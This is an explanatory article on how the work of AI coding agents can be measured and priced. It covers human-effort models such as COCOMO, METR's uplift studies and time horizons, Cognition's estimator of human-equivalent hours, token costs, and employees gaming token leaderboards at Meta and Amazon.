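# Measuring and auditing the work of AI agents without human effort as the yardstick

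## Why was work measured by hours and effort?

Effort-based measurement expresses the size, cost or value of a piece of work as the human time it takes. Law firms bill by the hour, builders quote labour in days, and software companies plan in person-months. For most office work nobody had a better unit. A report or a program has no weight or length that matters much, but people could record how long it took to make. Hours, person-months and the points that software teams assign to their tasks are all effort proxies, which use human effort to stand in for the cost or value of work.

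AI agents weaken the connection between human effort and the work done. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a command line. Given a bug report, a coding agent opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. A person may write two sentences of instructions and come back to a finished change, and an organisation can run a thousand such agents at once.

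Each agent of this kind runs on a language model, which reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a fragment of a longer one. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026), a proposal for estimating the cost of agents' software work, explains that providers charge by the token, with separate rates for input and output. A transcript is the step-by-step record of one agent run, with its messages, tool calls and their outputs. The AI company Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. An agent that books flights may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. Coding agents commonly deliver their work as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Colleagues can read the change,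 comment on it and ask for corrections before anyone merges it.

### The jobs that effort did

Suppliers priced work by estimating the hours, multiplying them by a rate and adding a margin. For software, the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), the reference document for a widely used estimation model, gives labour cost as effort in person-months times the average labour cost of a person-month. Suppliers also used the effort estimate to set a schedule, since six person-months of work would take three people about two months, or a little longer in practice because they have to communicate with one another.

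Effort also served as a sign of care. A client who received a forty-page analysis with all its figures reconciled could infer that somebody had spent days with the material and had probably noticed the obvious mistakes. This inference was never fully reliable, because people pad reports and copy from old ones, but padding also took time, which limited how much of it people did.

Finally, reviewers could keep up because people produced work slowly. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani argues that code review succeeded because experienced engineers could read code faster than their junior colleagues wrote it, though nobody had planned it that way. People also learned how their system fitted together by reading one another's changes. An agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, and reviewers have become the scarce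 resource.

One number could serve all these purposes because the price, schedule, care and pace of the work all depended on the same working hours. The purposes are otherwise largely unrelated, so there is no particular reason to expect a single replacement for hours to serve them all.

### From size to person-months

Software engineers went further than most professions in turning effort into formulas. Barry Boehm published the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, in 1981. Its successor, COCOMO II, rests on data from 161 completed projects, and its central equation is:

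effort = A × size^E × (product of the effort multipliers)

Effort is in person-months of 152 working hours, and size is in thousands of lines of code. A is 2.94, roughly the number of person-months per thousand lines when effort is proportional to size. The effort multipliers are ratings of conditions such as staff experience. Each one is 1.00 at its nominal setting, higher if the condition adds work, and lower if it saves work.

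The exponent E lets the effort per line vary with project size. It equals 0.91 plus one hundredth of the sum of five scale factors. These depend on how familiar the type of product is, how much freedom the requirements leave, how far the team has resolved the risks in its design, how well the parties work together, and how mature the organisation's process is.

For a program of 10,000 lines with every rating nominal, the scale factors are 3.72, 3.04, 4.24, 3.29 and 4.68. They sum to 18.97, so E is 0.91 + 0.1897 = 1.0997. With size in thousands of lines, the effort is 2.94 × 10^1.0997, which is 37.0 person-months, or about 5,600 hours. Softstar Systems, which sells an estimation tool, publishes the same exponent and the same 2.94. A companion equation gives a schedule of 11.6 months, which implies a team of about three. At an invented rate of $10,000 per person-month, the labour costs $370,000.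 Doubling the program to 20,000 lines raises the effort to 79 person-months, slightly more than double, because E is above 1.

In the manual's example of a 100,000-line program, the estimate ranges from 194 person-months with the best rating on every scale factor to 832 with the worst. As a check on the smaller case, Coding Horror's *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code* reproduces figures from the software author Steve McConnell. They put the COCOMO average for a 10,000-line project at 3,200 lines a year, or 37.5 person-months in total. The range for projects of that size is 2,000 to 25,000 lines a year, so one person could take anywhere from about five months to five years to write the same program.

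Lines of code have an awkward defect as a measure of size, which is that nobody knows the count until the program exists. Allan Albrecht of IBM published an alternative in 1979, the function point. As InformIT's *Function Points* recounts, Albrecht sized software by the transactions it processes and the databases it uses. An analyst counts five kinds of function: inputs, outputs, inquiries, internal files, and files that the program shares with other systems. The analyst then rates each one as low, average or high in complexity and applies a published weight. A small program for a lending library might come out like this:

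| Function | Count | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal file of books and loans (average) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Inputs: add a book, record a loan, record a return (low) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Output: monthly report of overdue books (average) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Inquiries: find a book, list a member's loans (low) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | | | 30 |

To estimate effort from points, COCOMO II first converts the points into lines of code, at 53 lines per point for the programming language Java and 128 for the older language C. Thirty points become 1,590 lines of Java or 3,840 lines of C. At nominal settings, the equation then yields 4.9 person-months for Java and 12.9 for C, although the library gets the same program in either language.

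Story points are a looser measure, used to rate tasks against one another by teams that follow agile methods, which break a project into short cycles called iterations. In an example from *Agile Estimating and Planning* (Cohn, 2010), a login screen is a 2 and a search feature is an 8, so the team considers the search feature four times as big. Teams often settle the numbers by planning poker, in which everyone reveals an estimate at the same moment, discusses the differences and tries again. Cohn's four estimators open with 8, 3, 2 and 5, and after discussion they show 5, 5, 5 and 8. To estimate how long a project will take, a team divides its total points by its velocity, the number of points it usually finishes in one iteration. A project of 300 points at a velocity of 20 takes 15 iterations, or thirty weeks if each lasts two. The numbers do not carry over from one team to another. *Agile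 Story-Point Estimation* (April 2026) warns that points are not objective and that two teams may rate the same task differently.

### Size and conversion

Each of these methods measures size and then converts it to human effort. *State of the Practice in Software Effort Estimation* (2014) gives effort as size divided by average productivity. COCOMO II converts size to effort using the constant 2.94, the exponent and the multipliers, while story-point estimation uses velocity. *Agile Estimation*, a guideline for practitioners, likewise treats size, velocity and effort as three separate concepts.

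In practice, measures of size include some effort. The manual explains that function point weights reflect the relative effort of building each function. Cohn's slides describe story points as a pure measure of size, but his later page, Mountain Goat Software's *What Are Agile Story Points?*, concludes that they are ultimately an estimate of effort. Even with lines of code, which look like the most physical measure, the manual aims to capture "the amount of intellectual work" that goes into a program. For code produced by a code generator, its rule is therefore to count the directives a person gave the generator and ignore the lines it produced. Under that rule, if an agent wrote 10,000 lines from a few paragraphs of instructions, only the instructions would count.

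### How accurate the estimates were

Even when people did all the work, the estimates were rough. Moløkken and Jørgensen compared ten surveys from six Western countries in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* and concluded that 60 to 80% of projects ran over budget or schedule, with an average overrun of 30 to 40%. The Standish Group, a consultancy, had reported a much more famous average overrun of 89%, but refused to disclose how it chose its sample. None of the other surveys drew a random sample, and many relied on managers to report their own overruns. Still, Jørgensen's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (2014) again put the average overrun at about 30% and found little change since the 1980s.

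Some of that error arises because clients who pick the lowest bid tend to pick the supplier that underestimated most. Jørgensen found no tendency to underestimate in less price-competitive work, such as in-house development.

Formal models did not clearly beat experienced people. *State of the Practice in Software Effort Estimation* covers industrial surveys in which about nine in ten companies relied on human judgement. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reviewed sixteen studies, and experts were more accurate on average in ten of them. That is a thin majority, since sixteen coin tosses give ten or more heads over a fifth of the time. *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (2016) argues that there is no clear case for the experts either.

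Both the size measures and the productivity estimates in the models contributed to the trouble. In the 2014 article, Jørgensen judged that none of the proposed size measures predicts effort very well, and that nobody has a good way to predict productivity, except perhaps by giving developers a realistic trial task. It is also unclear whether effort per line rises or falls as projects get larger. At nominal settings, COCOMO II assigns more effort per line to large projects, while most empirical studies suggest that they take less. Jørgensen suspects that the findings depend on how researchers run the analysis.

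People differ so much in how much they produce that time worked is an unreliable unit. Shustek (2010), in *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code*, retells a story about QuickDraw, the graphics library of the first Macintosh. A reporter asked Steve Jobs how many man-years it had taken to write. Bill Atkinson, who wrote it, told Jobs it had taken four years, on and off. Jobs then told the reporter twenty-four, reasoning that one Atkinson year equalled six ordinary ones.

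So the person-month was good enough for a budget with a generous margin, but poor for comparing one team with another. A replacement doesn't have to be very precise to match it.

### What agents take away

When agents write the code, a program's size can no longer be converted into human effort. An analyst can still count the lines in a program, and the library system still has 30 function points if an agent built it overnight. But the estimate of 37 person-months for a 10,000-line program would describe a team that never existed, so it can't be used to set a price or schedule. El-Ramly points out that COCOMO II, function points and story points all treat effort as a function of human labour, and proposes adding up the costs of model use, human oversight and infrastructure instead. People still spend time specifying and checking what agents produce, but the old productivity figures can't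 be used to estimate how much, because they come from projects in which people also wrote the code.

The size measures still describe what somebody received, though some do so better than others. Function points count things a user can see, such as a report or a search, so the counts remain useful even though their weights come from human effort. Story points depend on a team's sense of how hard a task would be. If the team gave the login screen 2 points and the search feature 8, but an agent finishes them in four and five minutes, the ratio of 2 to 8 no longer matches anything the team will experience.

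People are also tempted to reward the size of work, but Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into a target. Lines of code are the standard example in software. Shustek relates that in 1982 Apple's managers began to require programmers to report each week how many lines they had written. Atkinson had just rewritten part of QuickDraw so that it ran six times faster and was 2,000 lines shorter, and he entered "-2000" on the form. A programmer who wanted a higher figure would have left the slow code alone or added to it. Adding to it would have taken a person hours, which limited how far anyone could inflate the count, but an agent can write 2,000 needless lines in minutes.

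## Can agents' work still be counted in human hours?

One way to keep the hour as a unit is to estimate how long a person would have needed to produce what an agent produced, measured in human-equivalent hours. This unit is convenient because organisations already know what an hour of engineering costs them, and it reflects the effort behind a two-line fix that took a day to track down. But someone has to make the estimate, and the people best placed to do so are increasingly reluctant to work without AI.

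### Timing people with and without AI

The most direct method is an experiment that randomly assigns whether people may use AI. METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran one in early 2025 with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 2% to 39%.

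In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first (METR, 2026). They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Developers described each task in advance, learned by random draw whether they could use AI, and then recorded how long the task took. AI cut the time by 18% among returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% among new recruits, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

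METR does not trust either figure, mainly because developers left some tasks out of the experiment. In METR's survey, 30 to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Suppose, for example, that a developer has nine tasks that each take four hours by hand and 3.6 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI saves 39% of the time across all ten tasks, but if the developer holds back the tenth, the measured saving would be 10%.

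Some developers would not take part. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more of them away. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Developers' time also became harder to record. They often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long they had spent on the agent's task. Better pay might bring back the missing developers, but it would not solve this problem, because a person supervising three agents in the same hour has no natural way to divide the hour among them. METR concluded that the data were unreliable and that the true time saving was probably larger than they showed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and calls the method itself "now unreliable".

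The newest study design has no group that works without AI. In the pilot that METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes, participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, which removed the main reason for refusing. But the result compares one model with another, so a company cannot use it to work out how long an unaided person would have taken. To get that figure, researchers would have to chain such ratios back to the last reliable measurement of people without AI, and the errors would compound with each ratio.

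### The time horizon and its ceiling

METR's better-known measure gets round the problem by timing people separately, on tasks that agents also attempt. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions as the agents and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve for each agent:

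log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds and t is the human time for the task. The constant α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. If β is 0.69, each doubling of the human time halves the odds of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on a third of four-hour tasks, two thirds of one-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks.

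The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can keep working. METR bases it on the time needed by a newcomer, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, so an engineer who already knew the code would usually need less. Human time also leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an agent. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

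When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. There were too few long tasks, and too few people had done them. METR (2026) had enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, of which 31 were eight hours or longer, but it had measured human times for only five of those. The uncertainty was large even below 16 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When an agent solves nearly every task in the set, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which it stops succeeding.

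Short tasks have problems too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that METR lacked valid human timings for 29% of all its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. They refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that took people two minutes and tasks that took 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

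*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, examines how the results change if the human times are wrong. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another. Forecasters who care about the trend can tolerate that error, but it is too large for billing.

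METR later extended the method in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than the old ones. Models were weaker where the work called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

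Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but the human times for them are estimates because timing several people on a month-long project is very expensive. Cotra, who works at METR, also wonders whether counting work in human hours starts to break down once tasks take several weeks of full-time work. Unlike an hour of debugging, which is nearly impossible to divide among several people, a large project can be shared, so its length depends on how many people work on it and how well they coordinate.

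Agents may also find an hour-long task in a test set easier than an hour-long task at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about agents' work inside the two companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a different index into METR's hours. One would still expect a gap in this direction, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

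Companies still use human hours as a unit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", defined partly by its ability to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### Asking an AI for the hours

The time horizon rates models on a fixed set of tasks. A company that wants to measure what its agents did last month needs to know how many hours its own tasks would take a person, and nobody has timed those. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes a system for estimating these hours. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin. A second agent reviews the record of every completed Devin session, classifies the session as useful or not, and then estimates how long an engineer would have taken to produce the same result.

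A session that led to pull requests counts as useful if somebody merged at least one of them. Sessions without a pull request can also be useful, for instance when Devin traced a bug or reviewed a colleague's code, so a classifier decides which of these to count. It removes around 1 to 20% of sessions, depending on the customer. Typically, these are sessions where Devin lacked the access it needed or asked a question that the user never answered.

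For the useful sessions, the estimator is instructed to imagine how a person would have done the work. Devin's own path can be misleading because agents take detours, repair their own working environment and write summary reports that an engineer working alone would skip, so the estimate excludes time for these. It also covers only the work the user left to Devin. If the user supplied a bug report, the estimate includes the time to find the cause, but if the user supplied a plan for the fix, only the time to carry it out counts. The imagined engineer has all the expertise the task requires and, unless the session suggests otherwise, knows the general architecture of the code, though not every function in it.

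To calibrate the estimates, Cognition asked 126 users how long 258 of their sessions would have taken without Devin. It used 25 of these sessions to improve the estimator's instructions and held out the other 233 for testing. The raw estimates were consistently too low, so Cognition fitted a correction:

hours = 2.28 × (raw estimate)^0.923

The correction turns a raw estimate of one hour into 2.3 hours, and a raw estimate of four hours into 8.2. Multiplying every estimate by 2.08 works almost as well. Roughly half the hours in the corrected total therefore come from the correction, which is based on what customers' engineers said about their own work.

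On the 233 held-out sessions, the estimates and the users' answers had a correlation of 0.74 on a logarithmic scale, where mistaking one hour for two is as large an error as mistaking ten for twenty. Squaring the correlation shows that the estimates account for about 54% of the variation in the users' answers on that scale. About half the estimates were within a factor of two of the users' answers.

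Cognition also tried simpler predictors. In the 129 sessions with line counts, the number of lines changed explained only 27% of the variation. An estimator given only Devin's edits did better than the line count but worse than the full system. Cognition says this is because a lot of engineering effort goes into investigation and diagnosis, which are recorded in the session but often don't show in the finished code.

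METR tried something similar on its own staff, using 5,305 transcripts that seven of them had produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One OpenAI model condensed the transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. METR then divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent. It measured this time by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was running several agents in it, which avoids the timekeeping problem that had spoiled the experiment.

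The resulting savings ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to about 13 times for another. The person with the largest savings also ran the most agents at once, averaging more than two, while the others mostly ran one at a time. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit on the real gain because they cover only the work that people chose to give to an agent. For example, a researcher who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall. METR checked the estimates against 34 human estimates and got a log correlation of 0.83.

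In a harder test, Anthropic had its model Claude estimate the duration of 1,000 tasks from open-source projects using only the title and description of each ticket, a team's written request for a piece of work. Cognition gives Claude's log correlation as 0.46, compared with 0.67 for human developers who estimated the same tickets. Cognition attributes its own higher figure to having a full record of each session, and its comparison with the edits-only estimator supports that.

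Correlations are a poor basis for ranking the three methods. METR's 34 labels came from a handful of colleagues, while Cognition's came from users at many companies, and correlations tend to be higher when the jobs in a sample vary more in length. Cognition and METR also both compared the AI's estimates with people's estimates, which could agree closely and still be wrong about how long the work would have taken. The direction of the errors is more informative. Cognition's raw estimates were about half of people's estimates, whereas METR's were mostly higher, so a company evidently cannot apply one estimator's correction to another.

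### Do the errors cancel?

Cognition accepts that its individual estimates are often off by a factor of two or three in either direction. It argues that the errors are roughly unbiased and independent, so they cancel out over many sessions. Wu (2026) likewise tells Cognition's customers in *AI should earn its keep* that "the highs and lows average out". But the errors didn't fully cancel in Cognition's own results, where the users' estimates added up to 1.4 times the estimator's total even after the correction.

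This is because the correction makes the estimates unbiased on a logarithmic scale, but an unbiased total needs estimates that are unbiased in hours. Suppose the estimator gives two hours for a session, and the true figure is equally likely to be one hour or four. The estimate is in the middle on a log scale, since it is wrong by a factor of two either way, but the average of one and four is 2.5. A hundred such sessions would be estimated at 200 hours when the true total is about 250, and 10,000 sessions at 20,000 hours when the true total is about 25,000. Adding sessions shrinks the random error relative to the total, but the estimated total stays 20% too low.

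The shortfall grows with the size of the errors. If the log errors followed a bell curve and half of them lay within a factor of two, their standard deviation would be about 1.03, and the true total would be e^(1.03²/2), or about 1.7, times the estimated one. Cognition's 1.4 is somewhat smaller, but real errors do not follow the curve exactly and a few long sessions can dominate a sum, so the gap needs no other explanation.

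Cognition does not correct the gap, arguing that it makes the reported figure conservative. That is reasonable for a single total but makes comparisons between teams less fair. A team whose work is hard to estimate, such as one that hunts for obscure bugs, will have its hours understated more than a team that makes routine changes.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Cognition found that roughly half of the remaining disagreement was between users (an intraclass correlation of 0.58). Some engineers habitually give longer time estimates than others, and some really are faster. The resulting errors recur across a person's sessions, so collecting more sessions from the same person does not average them out. A hundred sessions from one engineer provide much less information than one session from each of a hundred engineers, and the difference can be calculated with a formula for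 clustered errors.

Many of these personal differences cancel out for a large customer with hundreds of users, but any error that the users share remains. They might all overestimate how long the work would have taken by hand, and Cognition acknowledges that the users it interviewed knew whom they were talking to, which might have biased their answers. A whole company might also differ from the rest because its code is unusually old or its engineers unusually quick. Cognition's labels came from eight deployments, a very small sample for estimating how far off a single customer's total might be. With enough sessions, the corrected total would settle near some fixed fraction of the engineers' own estimates, which could themselves be wrong.

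### Objections to the unit

Even perfect estimates would measure how much human time the work would have taken, not what it was worth. Cognition itself notes that an hour spent on a critical bug in a live product is worth far more than an hour on a project that is later cancelled. It chose hours because it regards measuring the dollar value of a change as an unsolved problem, and because managers already think in terms of time and salaries. Those are good reasons to prefer hours to lines of code, but Wu says that the estimate does not replace a calculation of return on investment.

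Human hours don't measure quality either. If Devin introduces a subtle bug and somebody merges it, the session still counts for its full hours, even if an engineer later spends days finding the bug. Hours are also of little help in predicting what an agent will cost to run, because a task's difficulty for people is only weakly related to the number of tokens an agent uses on it.

A more damaging objection is that people give agents work they would otherwise have skipped. One METR staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that they would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. These accounted for about 47% of the estimated hours, though the sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks", meaning time-consuming extras of low value. It also cites an internal survey at Anthropic in which 27% of the work done with Claude would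 not have happened otherwise.

The objection does not depend on the percentage, however. If a team could have spent 20 hours building an internal dashboard and never chose to, the dashboard was probably worth less to the team than 20 hours of its time. An estimator that credits the agent with 20 hours therefore probably overstates the dashboard's value. The dashboard may still be worth having now that it takes the team much less time, which is why METR treats its figures as an upper limit rather than discarding them. Cognition answers that it measures engineering capacity, and that how well a customer uses that capacity is a separate matter. That position is consistent, but it means that nobody should read the total as money saved.

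The estimates also need people who can say how long a task would take without AI, and METR's experiment found that many developers no longer wanted to work that way. Even people with recent experience of it are poor judges, and METR warns that developers' reports of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. Their answers will probably get worse as that experience recedes, and engineers who have always worked with agents will have no such experience to draw on. New measurements could help, and METR has considered shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, as well as fixed tasks that people do with or without AI. These would cost more every year as people became less willing to work without AI, and they would have to cover new kinds of work as agents took it on. Without new measurements, the human-equivalent hour would gradually come to refer to how people worked around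 2025.

### When the estimate decides who pays

These weaknesses matter more when money depends on the estimate. Alongside its estimator, Cognition introduced the AI Productivity Guarantee. Near the end of a customer's annual contract, Cognition converts the estimated hours into dollars at a standard global rate and compares that value with what the customer has consumed. If the estimated value is lower, Cognition issues credits of up to $10 million.

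Suppose a customer has used $500,000 worth of Devin, the rate is $100 an hour and the raw estimates total 3,000 hours. (All three figures are invented.) Multiplying the raw hours by the correction of 2.08 gives 6,240 hours, worth $624,000, so Cognition owes nothing. Without the correction, the hours would be worth $300,000, which is $200,000 short. The outcome depends on a constant that the seller fitted using its own users' answers, and the seller also set the rate and wrote the rules for which sessions count.

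Cognition has published its method in some detail, and several of its choices make it more likely to have to pay. It discards every session whose pull requests all went unmerged, it assumes an expert engineer, and it doesn't apply a correction that would have raised the total by 40%. But the test compares that total only with the customer's spending on Devin, and leaves out the time the customer's engineers spent writing instructions and checking the results. A customer whose engineers spent 2,000 hours reviewing Devin's work could therefore pass the test comfortably and still have lost money. METR's method does count at least the part of that time people spent typing to the agent.

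To check the estimator without rebuilding it, a customer can draw a random sample of sessions, ask several of its own engineers who haven't seen Cognition's figures to estimate how long each would have taken, and compare the totals. It would also be sensible to fix the hourly rate, the correction and the estimator's version in the contract, so that none of them can change during the year they are used to measure.

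## What do token counts and activity counts measure?

Providers meter the tokens in every request for billing, so an organisation can look up the total for any agent, team or month instead of estimating it. Activity is nearly as easy to count, for example by adding up the tool calls in agents' transcripts. In 2026 some large technology companies ranked their staff by token use, and the software company Salesforce began telling investors how many actions its agents had taken. Even accurate counts can be hard to interpret, because a high count can mean that an agent did a lot of work or that it repeated steps without making progress.

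### Where the tokens go

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding tasks, for a total of 16,000 runs. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works. The models date from 2025 and include OpenAI's GPT-5, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and Kimi-K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot. They all used the same agent software, OpenHands, without human help, so the differences between them do not come from different tools.

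On average, one of these tasks took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a coding question that a model answers in a single reply, and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Most of the difference is input, the text the model reads. In each round of an agent's work, the model writes a short message and calls a tool, perhaps to open a file, and the software adds the message and the tool's output to a history. The model keeps no memory between rounds, so the software sends it the whole history each time. If the agent opens a long file in round 3 of 30, the model reads that file again in each of the 27 remaining rounds.

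Providers reduce the cost of this by caching, which means keeping the processed form of text that the model has already read and charging less when it reads the text again. At the time of the study, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output. Suppose that the first round has 2,000 tokens of input, that each later round adds another 2,000, and that the model writes 300 tokens per round. (These numbers are invented.) If the cache works perfectly, the bill for a task comes to:

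| | 30 rounds | 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 60,000 tokens, 7.5¢ | 120,000 tokens, 15.0¢ |
| Cached input | 870,000 tokens, 10.9¢ | 3,540,000 tokens, 44.3¢ |
| Output | 9,000 tokens, 9.0¢ | 18,000 tokens, 18.0¢ |
| Total | 939,000 tokens, 27.4¢ | 3,678,000 tokens, 77.3¢ |

Doubling the number of rounds nearly quadruples the tokens, because total input grows roughly with the square of their number. Cached text is the largest item in both columns, even though a cached token costs an eightieth as much as an output token. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in the costs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where cached input cost more than any other kind of token in every phase, from planning to the final checks.

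So a token count mostly measures how much an agent reread. It is a rough measure even of cost, since at those rates a million tokens would cost 12.5 cents if they were all cached input and $10 if they were all output.

### Spending more on the same task

The same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task, so two engineers who give it the same bug can end up with quite different token counts by chance. On average, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The average comes from only four runs per task, so a company that repeated a task hundreds of times should expect a wider gap between its cheapest and most expensive runs. The gap also tended to be larger on expensive tasks.

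Using more tokens did not reliably lead to a better result. Bai and colleagues ranked each task's four runs from cheapest to most expensive and compared success rates across the ranks. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, success peaked at middling levels and then declined. Task difficulty can't explain these patterns, because each run was compared only with other runs of the same task.

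In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. For example, an agent that has misunderstood a bug may edit a file, fail the tests, reread the file and try another version of the same wrong idea. The misunderstanding would then cause both the failure and the high cost. Stopping such a run early would save money but would not fix the bug.

On the 230 tasks that all eight models solved, some models also consistently used far more tokens than others. Across all 500 tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Models that used more tokens generally solved more tasks, but Kimi-K2 used the most and solved the fewest. A company that switched from GPT-5 to Kimi-K2 would have used many more tokens and fixed fewer bugs.

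Agents can also use many tokens on tasks they fail to solve. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the 100 tasks that no model solved than on the tasks that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably detect when a task is beyond their ability, so they keep searching and retrying.

Tokens are also a poor substitute for human effort. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each task would take a professional developer. The Kendall correlation between these estimates and the tokens agents used was 0.32, where 1 means that the two rankings agree on every pair of tasks and 0 means that they agree as often as they disagree. Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour. Of the tasks in that longer group,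 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task in the under-15-minute group. Some of the mismatch may arise because the experts' estimates are guesses in a few broad bands. The agents' own forecasts of their token use were also weak.

### Ranking staff by tokens

Some companies nevertheless encouraged staff to use as many tokens as they could. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes Claudeonomics, a leaderboard that the employee built without being asked. It tracked token use across Meta's more than 85,000 employees and gave the top 250 users titles such as "Token Legend". Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. OpenAI also had a leaderboard, and its top user used 210 billion tokens in one week in March.

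Meta's top user used 281 billion tokens. Munis calculates that this person could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens, a price for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The real bill was probably much lower, because agents mostly reread cached text. If 90% of the tokens were cached input at a tenth of the price, and the rest cost $5 per million, the total would be about $270,000.

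Some Meta employees kept agents running for hours to raise their token counts on the leaderboard. Its maker took it down two days after the news site The Information reported on it, and explained that people had shared its data outside the company. Meta said it had not asked for the removal, and it has an official dashboard of token use for software engineers, so the removal is not evidence that Meta had come to distrust token counts.

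Amazon had a similar problem. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, relays a Financial Times report that employees ran the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb its leaderboard. Amazon had told them that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway. This is gaming, which means raising a measure without raising what it is meant to track. It is unclear how much of either company's total came from gaming. Gaming a token count takes very little effort, since an employee could type one sentence asking an agent to summarise every file in a large codebase, and the agent could use millions of tokens doing it.

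The companies had reasons to encourage heavy use. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's situation was unhealthy but told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

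Huang did not explain why half a salary was the right amount, and Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, so it profits when companies process more. Bosworth's example is more interesting, but it concerns one engineer whom he had already picked out as his best. That engineer may be unusually good at finding work for agents, in which case a colleague who spent as much would not produce as much.

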